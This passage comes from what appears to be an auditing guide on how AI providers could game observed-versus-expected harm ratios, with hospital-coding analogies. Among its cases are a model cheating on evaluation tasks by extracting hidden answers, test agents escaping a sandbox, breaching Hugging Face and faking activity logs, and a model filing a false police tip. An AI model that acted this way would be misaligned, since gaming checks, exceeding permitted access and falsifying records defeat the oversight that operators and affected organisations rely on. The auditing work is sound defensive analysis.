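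Judging from these cases, the most defensible rule is to label by technique, using a published list and only the text that came before the reply. Intent should affect the label only through facts the provider knew in advance, such as verified status.

### Why labelling by outcome is circular

A label based on outcome treats each failure by the chatbot as evidence that its user was hostile. If two people send the same message, and the chatbot refuses one and gives the other a harmful answer, the first conversation counts as ordinary and the second as an attack, although only the chatbot's behaviour differed. This is realistic, since Angell and colleagues found that a chatbot can refuse a request on most tries and give a harmful answer on a few.

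If a provider applied the rule to every harm, its benign and sensitive strata would contain no harms, and the chatbot would look perfectly safe for ordinary users no matter how it behaved.

Outcomes can also affect risk adjustment through the choice of test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report for a pair of voice models, describes two sets of "adversarially selected" prompts. OpenAI built the first set from real voice conversations that its previous voice models had handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and OpenAI warns that the scores don't reflect rates in real use. But a developer that used the older models as its reference system would get an inflated E, because the prompts were chosen from those models' failures. The smaller of the older models gave unsafe answers to 40% of the prompts about illicit behaviour, and its successor to 6%, which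 would be an O/E of 0.15. Much of that improvement is probably real, since OpenAI found a similar gap on prompts it had generated from its written policies. But even a successor that was no safer would have tended to look better on the first set.

A new model can also score higher than its predecessor on one of the two sets but not the other. On emotional reliance, the larger new model scored 0.82 on the real conversations, against 0.88 for its predecessor, a drop OpenAI reports as not statistically significant. On the generated prompts it scored 0.91 against 0.72. OpenAI explains that real users bring more ambiguity, longer histories and more persistence, while the generated prompts pose clear, deliberate risks. So a reference rate measured on one kind of adversarial conversation can't be used for the other.

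### What the label can do to the ratio

The effect of the label depends on how the provider then treats adversarial conversations. The table gives the invented chatbot's O/E ratio under three treatments. The last column assumes that the provider also retroactively labels half of the 460 harms outside the adversarial stratum as adversarial.

| Treatment of adversarial conversations | Label fixed before the reply | Half of the other harms labelled afterwards |
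|---|---|---|
| Counted in O and E | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Left out of O and E | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Left out of O only | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Leaving the adversarial stratum out of the report removes 638 harms from O and 500 from E, so the ratio becomes 460 ÷ 415, or 1.11. Labelling another 230 harmful conversations adversarial then removes half of the remaining harms from O. E barely changes, because those conversations contributed only about 0.07 expected harms in total. The ratio falls to 230 ÷ 415, or 0.55, so a chatbot that caused 20% more harm than the reference appears to cause 45% less.

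If the adversarial conversations stay in the report, the same 230 labels add only about 2 to E, and the ratio remains 1.20. An auditor of a report that excludes adversarial traffic should therefore treat each label's date as the most important fact about it.

The bottom row arises when a provider leaves out harms from attacks because it holds attackers responsible for what they extract, but still includes the attacks it expected when calculating E. This could happen by accident if the team that counts harms applies a misuse exemption and the team that calculates E doesn't know about it.

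Publishing the result for each stratum shows customers how the chatbot treats ordinary users and still includes the attacks. A provider can make a reasonable case for reporting on ordinary users alone, since most customers want to know how the chatbot will treat them and a few persistent attackers can dominate the total. But attackers' victims are often other people, and E already allows for the difficulty of attacks.

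### Three time horizons for one model

No AI developer is known to have improved a harm rate by changing its adversarial label. In the closest documented case, one classification rule changed a headline measure of capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

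Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
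|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became very wide. Similarly, dropping adversarial conversations would remove 58% of the recorded harms from the invented chatbot's report.

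These figures measure what Sol can do, not how much harm it causes. METR was not gaming the results, because it published all three and explained the rule behind each. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. A developer could do the same with a harm rate by publishing the ratio both with and without adversarial traffic.

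METR also believes that its prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. The adversarial share of a chatbot's traffic may likewise depend partly on the chatbot. If a chatbot refuses vaguely, more users will rephrase their requests, and a detector that looks for rephrasing will then flag more users as attackers.

### When a developer blames the user

In lawsuits over liability, developers have attributed deaths to misuse. No public evidence shows a developer using the same argument to decide which harms to count, but the court filings show what such an argument would look like. More filings are likely. A California court has coordinated several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI reports that plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more.

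Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI later that year. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. The Decoder reports that the family also accuses OpenAI of releasing the model he used, GPT-4o, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

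OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

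OpenAI also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. According to Radio Royal, OpenAI's grounds were that he used the service without a parent's consent, used it for self-harm, and bypassed its safeguards. Each ground would raise a different problem as a rule for applying the adversarial label.

- **No parental consent.** This is the child who gets past the age limit. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. If so, the provider had the relevant fact before it replied.
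- **Use for self-harm.** PC Gamer describes OpenAI's point that its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. A company can reasonably set that condition, and a court may give it weight. As a counting rule it would be circular, because every suicide would prove a breach of the policy and so leave the count. The self-harm category would always contain zero deaths.
- **Bypassed safeguards.** This argument concerns technique. By the family's account, ChatGPT itself had earlier invited him to mention it if he was asking from a writing or world-building angle. When it later responded to a question with crisis resources, he replied that he was building a character, and it answered. A detector reading only his messages would find a typical jailbreak, while a labeller who also saw the chatbot's earlier reply might conclude that he had accepted its suggestion.

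The family's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored his messages as they arrived and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If these figures are right, a labeller working only from what OpenAI knew at the time would have put many of the conversations in a stratum for users in crisis.

Outsiders who count incidents don't have to accept the developer's attribution. In *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), the OECD classes the death as an AI incident while noting that OpenAI denies responsibility and cites misuse. The OECD's definition covers direct and indirect harm, so the user's conduct doesn't remove a case from its list. But the entry relies on press reports of allegations and can't establish what caused the death.

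The lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University involve a user accused of intending harm to others. One victim's widow claims that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in the accused man's conversations, according to Hindustan Times. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. If the man's questions were as ordinary as that argument implies, a detector would probably have labelled many of the conversations benign or sensitive. The provider should not change those labels after an arrest, even though people now believe they know the user's purpose. Whether to count the shooting as a harm caused by the chatbot is a separate decision about O.

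### Four tests of the label

These tests are inferences from hospital auditing and the arithmetic of the ratio. All of them need access to conversation logs.

Before the model answers, the provider's classifier reads the conversation up to the user's latest message and records a label, a version number and the time in a log that staff can't edit. If the report counts replies, each reply takes the label recorded just before it. If it counts conversations, the provider needs a fixed rule, such as using the label on the opening message.

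Some existing safety systems may prevent harm but can't supply this label, because they use information from during or after the reply. For example, OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol that monitor the model while it generates an answer, and others that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. The auditor should count the labels that changed after the reply, separately for harmful conversations and the rest. Finding 230 late labels among the 1,098 harmful conversations and almost none among the other ten million would strongly suggest manipulation.

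**Relabel blind, with the reply hidden.** Where the provider has no reliable log of early labels, the auditor can reconstruct them.

1. Draw conversations from the adversarial stratum and mix in others from outside it, so that the labellers can't assume every case carried the label.
2. Cut each conversation just before the reply that the grader judged. Cut the harmless ones at similar points, or their length will give away the outcome.
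3. Remove the original label, any complaint and any later ban on the account.
4. Have two people label each conversation separately, using the provider's written definition.

The labellers should see the chatbot's earlier replies. Otherwise, a user who follows the chatbot's own suggestion looks like they invented a trick.

**Reviewers can compare the label's share of traffic with independent measures.** Relabelling 19,300 conversations raises the invented chatbot's adversarial share from 0.50% to 0.69%. If attacks had really risen by 39%, an old, unchanged detector should also have flagged more conversations, and other providers might have noticed a similar rise.

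A measure of adversarial use is not independent if it changes with the provider's own safeguards. OpenAI states that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and concedes that they can create friction for benign users. It doesn't describe using blocks to define adversarial traffic. But if the invented provider labelled blocked conversations as adversarial, and the adversarial stratum grew tenfold at the expense of the sensitive stratum, E would rise from 915 to 5,190 and the ratio would fall to 0.21, without any change in what users wanted.

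With honest labels, 58% of the invented chatbot's harmful conversations are adversarial, against 0.49% of the harmless ones. A large gap is normal because attacks succeed more often than ordinary questions go wrong, so the auditor needs to compare the original labels with the blind ones within each group. If the provider labelled 230 more harmful conversations as adversarial after the event, the original rate among harmful conversations would be 79% and the blind rate 58%, while the two rates among harmless conversations would match.

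### Where to draw the sample

Blind relabelling takes much less time if the auditor samples from the adversarial stratum rather than from all traffic. After the 19,300 conversations move, the stratum contains 69,300, of which 28% are falsely labelled. A random sample of 200 from the stratum should contain about 56 falsely labelled conversations. A random sample of 1,000 from all traffic should contain about two, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of containing none. The auditor would have to read about 29,000 conversations from all traffic to find 56.

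Finding 56 false labels in a sample of 200 gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 35%, or between 15,000 and 24,000 false labels in the stratum. This estimate is precise enough to show a serious problem and to start correcting the published ratio. At five minutes per conversation, each labeller needs about two working days.

The same sample would miss labels added after the event. In that case only 230 of the stratum's 50,230 conversations are falsely labeled, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one of them. To catch them, the auditor has to sample the stratum's harmful conversations separately.

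| | Honest labels | 19,300 conversations moved in | Half of the other harms labelled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of adversarial stratum | 50,000 | 69,300 | 50,230 |
| Label rate among harmful conversations | 58% | 59% | 79% |
| Label rate among harmless conversations | 0.49% | 0.69% | 0.49% |
| False labels expected in 200 random conversations from the stratum | 0 | 56 | 1 |
| False labels expected in 200 harmful conversations from the stratum | 0 | 4 | 53 |

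Two samples of 200 conversations, one random and one of only harmful ones, would catch both kinds of gaming. If the provider excludes adversarial traffic from its report, the auditor still needs those conversations, because they contain the false labels.

The auditor uses a third sample, from the sensitive stratum, to find attacks that the provider's detector missed. Those conversations have risk scores that are too low, which makes the provider look worse than it is. An auditor who looks only for errors in the provider's favour will overstate the inflation.

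### Allowing for honest disagreement

The zeros in the honest column hold only if labellers make no mistakes. Suppose that blind labellers wrongly reject 10% of real attacks and wrongly accept 10% of false ones. They would still reject 20 of 200 conversations from a stratum with no false attacks in it, and about 65 of 200 from the inflated stratum. The auditor should therefore have the same labellers label a sample from an earlier quarter, mixed in with the current one, and compare the number of rejections from each. If the labellers were wrong 30% of the time, the counts would be 60 and 82, and a sample of 200 from each quarter would be barely large enough to distinguish them.

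Detectors also mislabel conversations by accident, and these mistakes add up because attacks are so rare. A detector that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 500 would put almost 20,000 false labels in the invented chatbot's adversarial stratum, about as many as the provider moved deliberately. The sample doesn't show which labels were deliberate. The effect on the ratio depends on whether the error rate changed. If the detector made the same mistakes when the provider measured the reference rate, that rate already reflects them and E is about right, but if the mistakes began this quarter, E is too high, whatever the reason.

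Some disagreements between labellers come from the definition. Two labellers may both understand a conversation correctly and still disagree about whether an unverified security researcher counts as an attacker. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' two detectors agreed little better than chance because each was built to detect a different thing. Practising on the four hard cases beforehand would expose most of these differences, and the provider should write the answers into its definition before the quarter begins.

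For the disputes that remain, the auditor can report a range. If both labellers reject 40 of the 200 conversations and only one rejects another 30, the false share is between 20% and 35%, or about 14,000 to 24,000 conversations, before allowing for sampling error. The provider's explanation should count most for the 30 disputed conversations and very little for the 40 that both labellers rejected.

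## Testing how harms are classified

Inflated risk scores and false adversarial labels raise the expected harms, E. A provider can reach the same O/E ratio by lowering the observed harms, O. It can do this without deleting records, by moving harms to a category, severity level or cause that the report leaves out. Each case stays in the logs under a new heading, often with a sensible explanation, so an auditor who checks only for missing records will find nothing wrong.

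Hospitals have moved deaths between categories on a large scale, intentionally or not. Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI developer reclassifying harms to improve a published rate. But in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and auditors can usefully practise on the public arguments that followed about causes, dates and legal thresholds.

### Six ways a harm can leave the count

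The invented chatbot caused 1,098 harms, and its provider has to remove 183 of them to report a ratio of 1.00.

| Route | Example | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Lower severity grade | A reviewer changes a dangerous dosage answer from grade 3 to grade 2, and the report starts at grade 3 | Fewer cases at grade 3, more at grade 2 |
| Merged or narrowed category | "Self-harm" becomes "instructions for self-harm", so encouragement no longer counts | One category shrinks while an uncounted one grows |
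| New grader or policy wording | New instructions permit translations of abusive text | The rate drops on the day of the change |
| Different cause | Staff blame a misconfigured test or a business partner's mistake | More cases under causes that the report excludes |
| Closed time window | A user reports an injury after the provider has finalised the quarter | Harms that belong to no reporting period |
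| Legal or contractual threshold | The report counts only injuries that needed hospital treatment | Many events just under the line |

Any of these decisions can be right. A translation of an insult may well be harmless, and some failures are a partner's fault. But 183 harms spread evenly come to only about 30 per route, few enough for each change to look routine. An auditor should therefore judge each change and also add up the effect of all the changes in a quarter.

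Severity ratings leave the most room for gaming, because mild cases usually far outnumber severe ones. If OpenAI had downgraded every severe flag to mild in its simulation of GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks, the number of mild flags would have risen by less than half a percent.

### Pneumonia deaths under other codes

American hospitals record one principal diagnosis for each patient, plus any number of secondary ones. A patient with severe pneumonia may also have sepsis or respiratory failure, and a coder can often defend any of the three as the principal diagnosis. *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia* (Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues, 2014) explains that this choice matters because the death rates that hospitals publish for pneumonia leave out severe cases with sepsis or respiratory failure as the principal diagnosis.

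National hospital data for 2003 and 2009 show how far patients moved.

| Principal diagnosis | Admissions per 1,000 people, 2003 | 2009 | Deaths in hospital, 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Sepsis, with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis | 0.4 | 1.1 | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory failure, with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis | 0.44 | 0.48 | 25.1% | 19.2% |
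| All three | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3% | 8.8% |

The death rate fell in every group and rose in the total, as happens in stage migration.

Multiplying each group's admissions per 1,000 people by its death rate and adding the results gives a total that does not change when patients are moved between the three groups. Deaths per 1,000 people fell by about 47% among patients with a principal diagnosis of pneumonia, but by about 5% across all three groups together.

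How much care improved is still debatable. The rates in the table adjust only for age and sex. With a further adjustment for patients' other illnesses, the combined death rate fell from 8.3% to 7.8%. Patients may have been sicker in 2009, or hospitals may have recorded more of their illnesses. *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* makes fuller recording plausible, because it found that the average number of diagnosis codes per admission at a single institution rose by 16.6% a year. Ruhnke and colleagues objected that most of the fall in pneumonia mortality found by earlier studies came before 2003, so a later shift in coding can't explain it.

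The shift also distorts comparisons between hospitals, because some use the sepsis and respiratory-failure codes much more than others. Rothberg and colleagues recalculated hospitals' results under a broader definition that included pneumonia patients given those codes. For 28.3% of hospitals, this changed whether they were classified as better or worse than expected. Among the fifth of hospitals that used the codes most heavily, 40.9% got a worse classification and 7.6% got a better one. Among the fifth that used them least, 20% got a better classification and none got a worse one. The hospitals that had moved the most patients out of the pneumonia group therefore benefited most from the narrow definition, and an auditor could have predicted which hospitals would do worse under the broader one.

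Patients moved into a group can also make that group's figures look better. In England the death rate among patients admitted with sepsis as the main diagnosis fell from 17.8% in 2016–17 to 15.7% in 2018–19, then rose to 16.2%, according to *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*. Over the first of those years, 84 secondary diagnoses became more common in these patients' records and 27 became less common. Of the 84, 53 were linked to higher mortality. A risk model that uses secondary diagnoses would probably have raised the group's expected deaths while its actual death rate was falling.

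Clinical measurements can reveal this kind of change because coders don't produce them. At the institution with the fast-growing code counts, coded sepsis rose by 9.7% a year, but the bodily signs of widespread inflammation that accompany sepsis did not become more common, and positive blood cultures fell by 6.3% a year. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents to these measurements are complaints, support tickets and incidents that outsiders discover.

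### Thresholds in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from taking high-risk actions, to measure the models' full ability, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. By 23 July the European Commission had confirmed that OpenAI notified it of the incident.

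California reached a different result. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

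- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

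An auditor would need to check this list against the reporting duty, which is in a different code. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

With no reported deaths or injuries, only the deception clause could plausibly cover the breach. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer, but they did so during an evaluation. Someone who wanted to include the breach could argue that OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, not falsified logs. Someone who wanted to exclude it could reply that nobody had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both readings are honest, so the count could be either one or zero.

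The European threshold isn't much clearer. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts think it doesn't apply to incidents like this one, while a Commission official thinks it can if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

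OpenAI's other incidents that summer also had mixed outcomes. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages of a German developers' wiki between 11 May and 2 July, and that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv found in September that the company had filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as "RubyGems", although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and calls the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

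So OpenAI's incident total for 2026 could be 80 by the attorney general's count and far lower if only formal reports are counted. The evidence doesn't suggest that OpenAI kept any event under a threshold on purpose. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach itself, and it has asked California to require monitoring for such incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But an auditor should never accept "no reportable incidents" as a harm count. The developer should also list the events that fell below the reporting threshold, with the clause that excluded each one and the facts behind that decision. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation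 and internal use, which would leave fewer of these judgements to the developer.

### Causes and dates

Most of these incidents have more than one cause. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the production systems of outside organisations. Hardwareluxx reports that a misconfiguration apparently gave the models internet access and that they got in through weak passwords or unprotected endpoints. The test setup and the models' actions can both be causes, but if a report allows only one cause per incident, classifying these as "misconfigured test" removes all three from the count of harms caused by the model.

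Blaming the test setup doesn't always favour the developer. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state attributes the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI running dangerous models in a flawed testing environment. OpenAI's spokesperson refers to "misaligned model activity" and says every major AI lab has identified this challenge. A report that counted only harms caused by the model's own behaviour would exclude the breach under the state's account but include it under the company's.

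US government guidance from October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The definition excludes actions that an adversary mainly directed, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. This is a reasonable way to separate two engineering problems, but a finding of "prompt injection" then removes an event from the category, just as an adversarial label can remove a conversation from a harm rate. A misconfigured test is harder to classify, because a model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for its assigned target has arguably done what its operator told it to do.

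An auditor can avoid most of this by having staff record the outcome first, then every cause that applies. The published total should include every harm, whatever its cause, with a breakdown underneath.

Harms can also be left out of a report because of their dates. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A report on July that closed at the end of August would have missed the tip, as would a report on October that counted only that month's events. In the same disclosure, Anthropic said a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website in May and August. The May filings came before the company announced three breaches at the end of July. A review that searches for break-ins may miss a form submitted to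 the wrong website.

Limiting the period that outsiders may examine has the same effect. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The editing of the German wiki lasted 53 days, but only the last seven fall within that period.

The simplest rule is to assign each harm to the date it happened and to revise old quarters when late cases arrive. Suppose 8% of the invented chatbot's harms come to light after its provider closes the quarter's count. The first published count would be about 1,010, and the ratio would be 1.10 instead of 1.20. If the reference rates came from a count that stayed open for a year, the mismatch would favor the provider every quarter. The provider should either keep both counts open for the same length of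 time or publish the ratio again after a year. California's law lets the developer decide whether to update a report. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it and afterwards "may file an amended report", according to the text reproduced by CounselStack.

### How much the count depends on the grader

A grader model can read far more replies than people can, but its verdicts depend on the model used and on its instructions. Those instructions must specify how to classify cases such as the translations of offensive text that OpenAI decided to allow. Human raters also disagree, as the two raters of medical chatbots did.

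When harms are rare, high overall agreement between graders is weak evidence that they classify harms the same way. Suppose two graders each flag 100 of the same 100,000 replies, and 50 of those replies are flagged by both. The graders agree on 99.9% of replies and report identical harm rates, yet each rejects half of the harms the other flagged. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.50. A developer that reports how well its grader agrees with people should therefore report agreement on flagged replies separately.

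An auditor can find out how a change of grader affected a count by regrading old cases. For example, if a provider changes both its grader and its policy wording between two quarters, the auditor can take the cases flagged in the earlier quarter, with the replies exactly as users saw them, and run both graders on them under both wordings.

| Harms found in the same old cases | Old wording | New wording |
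|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 1,000 | 920 |
| New grader | 950 | 880 |

The provider had published 1,000 harms for the earlier quarter. Regrading the same replies with the new grader and the new wording gives 880, a 12% fall with no change in the chatbot. If the current quarter has 915 harms on similar traffic, the published count falls by 8.5%, but the like-for-like count rises by 4%. The wording matters more than the grader in this example, so the auditor should read the policy change first.

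Expected harms need the same treatment. If the reference rates come from the old grader and wording, E is still 915 and the ratio is 1.00. If the new grader and wording would also find 12% fewer harms in the reference system's replies, E should be about 805 and the ratio 1.14. A provider that tightens its definition of harm but keeps its old reference rates therefore lowers its ratio by the full effect of the stricter definition.

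Model graders can give different verdicts on the same reply when run twice. The auditor should run each combination at least twice and ignore differences no larger than those between repeat runs. The test also requires the old grader. If the provider has retired it, outside graders can read samples from both quarters, mixed together.

Outside graders are also needed to check whether either version of the grader was right. They should not see the original verdict, the severity grade, the date or the staff's explanation of the cause, because a note such as "test environment error" is likely to persuade them that nothing serious happened. Each grader should decide separately whether the reply was harmful, how severe the harm was and what caused it, using the wording that applied when the quarter began. If the outside grader is itself a model, it should come from a different developer, since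 a grader from the same family may make the same mistakes.

### Sampling the closed cases

Suppose the invented chatbot's monitoring flags 5,000 conversations in the quarter. Reviewers confirm 915 as harms and close the other 4,085, but 183 of those were real harms. The provider reports a ratio of 1.00, but the true ratio is 1.20.

The wrongly closed cases make up 4.5% of closed cases, so a random sample of 200 should contain about nine. The chance that it contains none is about (1 − 183/4,085)²⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10,000. Reading the sample takes two days, which is probably less work than any other test in an audit.

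Such a sample gives only a rough estimate. Nine errors in 200 give a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, or about 90 to 340 wrongly closed cases, which puts the true ratio between 1.10 and 1.37. This range is enough to reject the reported figure. A sample of 800 would narrow it to about 130 to 240 cases. If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 200, there could still be about 60 in the whole set, which would put the ratio at 1.07.

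The auditor can learn more by first checking that every flagged case has exactly one recorded outcome and that the outcomes total 5,000. In this invented breakdown, most of the errors are in two small groups.

| Outcome | Cases | Wrongly closed | Errors expected in 200 drawn at random | Errors expected in 40 from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as harm | 915 | – | – | – |
| Closed: harmless | 3,300 | 33 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
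| Closed: below the severity cut-off | 420 | 100 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Closed: duplicate | 150 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Closed: other cause | 130 | 30 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Closed: outside the period | 85 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Total | 5,000 | 183 | 9 | 26.5 |

Drawing 40 cases from each group of closed cases takes the same reading time and finds about three times as many errors. It also shows the auditor that the severity cut-off and the attribution of causes need attention. But each error found in a large group then stands for many cases. One error among 40 cases closed as harmless would scale up to more than 80 errors, so an auditor who wants an accurate total should read more of that group.

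Adding up outcomes across all categories can reveal reclassification even without a sample. If harms move from a counted category to an uncounted one, as pneumonia deaths moved to sepsis, the total for all categories stays the same while the published total falls. The provider should therefore publish counts for every category, including those it doesn't treat as harm, before and after a change of definition. These counts would have made OpenAI's merger of hate and harassment in the GPT-5.6 card much easier to judge.

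Reviewers also sometimes confirm harmless cases by mistake, so the auditor should sample confirmed cases too. If 5% of the 915 confirmed cases were harmless, the true count would be about 1,052 and the ratio 1.15. As with detector errors, reviewers' mistakes largely cancel out if they were already making them when the provider measured its reference rates, so the auditor also needs a sample of closed cases from that period.

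### Complaints and discoveries by outsiders

Sampling closed cases can't find harms that the monitoring never flagged. If 100 such harms are spread among 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing them all. The auditor needs a second list of harms from a source that the provider's graders don't control.

User complaints can supply one, and they also allow an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count animals by catching them twice:

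total harms ≈ harms on the provider's list × harms on the second list ÷ harms on both

If outside graders confirm that 120 complaints describe real harms, and 100 of those are among the provider's 915, the estimated total is 915 × 120 ÷ 100, or 1,098. This is the true figure in this example.

The formula is accurate only if a harm is as likely to produce a complaint whether or not the provider counted it. But obvious harms attract both complaints and flags, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Complaints can also increase the overlap by causing the provider to open cases, so the auditor should leave out harms that the provider learned of only through a complaint. Many people harmed by a chatbot never complain, including some who don't realise that its answer was wrong. For these reasons, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

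Discoveries by outsiders are rarer but harder to dismiss. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents only through independent research, disclosures by AI companies and by organisations that agents had breached, and government evaluators. When outsiders discover an incident, the auditor can check whether it appears in the developer's log. If it was logged early and in a sensible category, the auditor can trust the log more. If it is missing, the monitoring failed. If staff logged it but closed the case, the auditor should read every other case they closed for the same reason.

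## Choosing a measure that is harder to game

An auditor runs the tests described so far after a provider has published its figure. The designer of the measure can act earlier, by reducing how much a provider gains from gaming it. Every way of doing this makes the figure less accurate or less fair to some providers, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

### Use only risk factors the provider cannot set

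A designer could base the official risk scores only on facts outside the provider's control, such as those in the auditor's independent model, the date, and the language of the first message. Such scores predict harm poorly, because two people who write from the same country in the same language get the same score even if one wants a recipe and the other wants a weapon.

England has published hospital death ratios both with and without adjustment for palliative-care coding, a risk factor that hospitals can influence. The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) adjusted for it until 2024. The Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which the health service introduced in 2011, does not. NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that the SHMI leaves it out because NHS trusts vary considerably in how they record palliative care.

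| | SHMI | HSMR in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | All, in hospital or within 30 days of discharge | About 80% of deaths in hospital |
| Palliative care | No adjustment | Adjusts if the code appears at any point in the stay |
| Patient's other illnesses | Three categories | A continuous score |
| Deprivation and earlier emergency admissions | No adjustment | Adjusts for both |

In 2022 Telstra, which then published the HSMR, was considering whether to drop the palliative-care code from its model. Its slides, *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), compare the model with and without the code. The share of stays with the code ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% across the country, and trusts without their own palliative-care team found it harder to record. Telstra still advised keeping the code, because the model predicted deaths worse without it in every diagnosis group. It also warned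 that removing the code would create the opposite unfairness, since trusts that really do treat more dying patients would get higher ratios.

A designer can't use a risk model's accuracy to judge whether a risk factor is safe from gaming. A code that doctors enter because a patient is dying will predict death well whether or not a hospital misuses it. Similarly, a chatbot label based on the outcome will predict harm.

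Telstra later commissioned a review from Simon Jones, a professor of population health at New York University, who advised that removing the code would make the model fairer. The company dropped it from a new version of the ratio, HSMR+, which it launched in 2024. (This account comes from Telstra Health UK itself, in a sponsored article.)

Telstra had also tested a compromise that counted only palliative-care codes recorded on admission. This would stop a hospital from adding the code after its own treatment had failed. In the diagnosis groups that the HSMR covers, the share of stays with the code in 2021–22 would have fallen from 2.8% to 1.5%. But the gap between the highest and lowest trusts stayed at 2.6 percentage points, so the rule did not reduce differences in recording habits. Labelling a chatbot's conversations before it replies probably has the same limit. It prevents labels based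 on the outcome, but a detector that applies the label too readily would still do so.

### How much a hospital's standing depends on the measure

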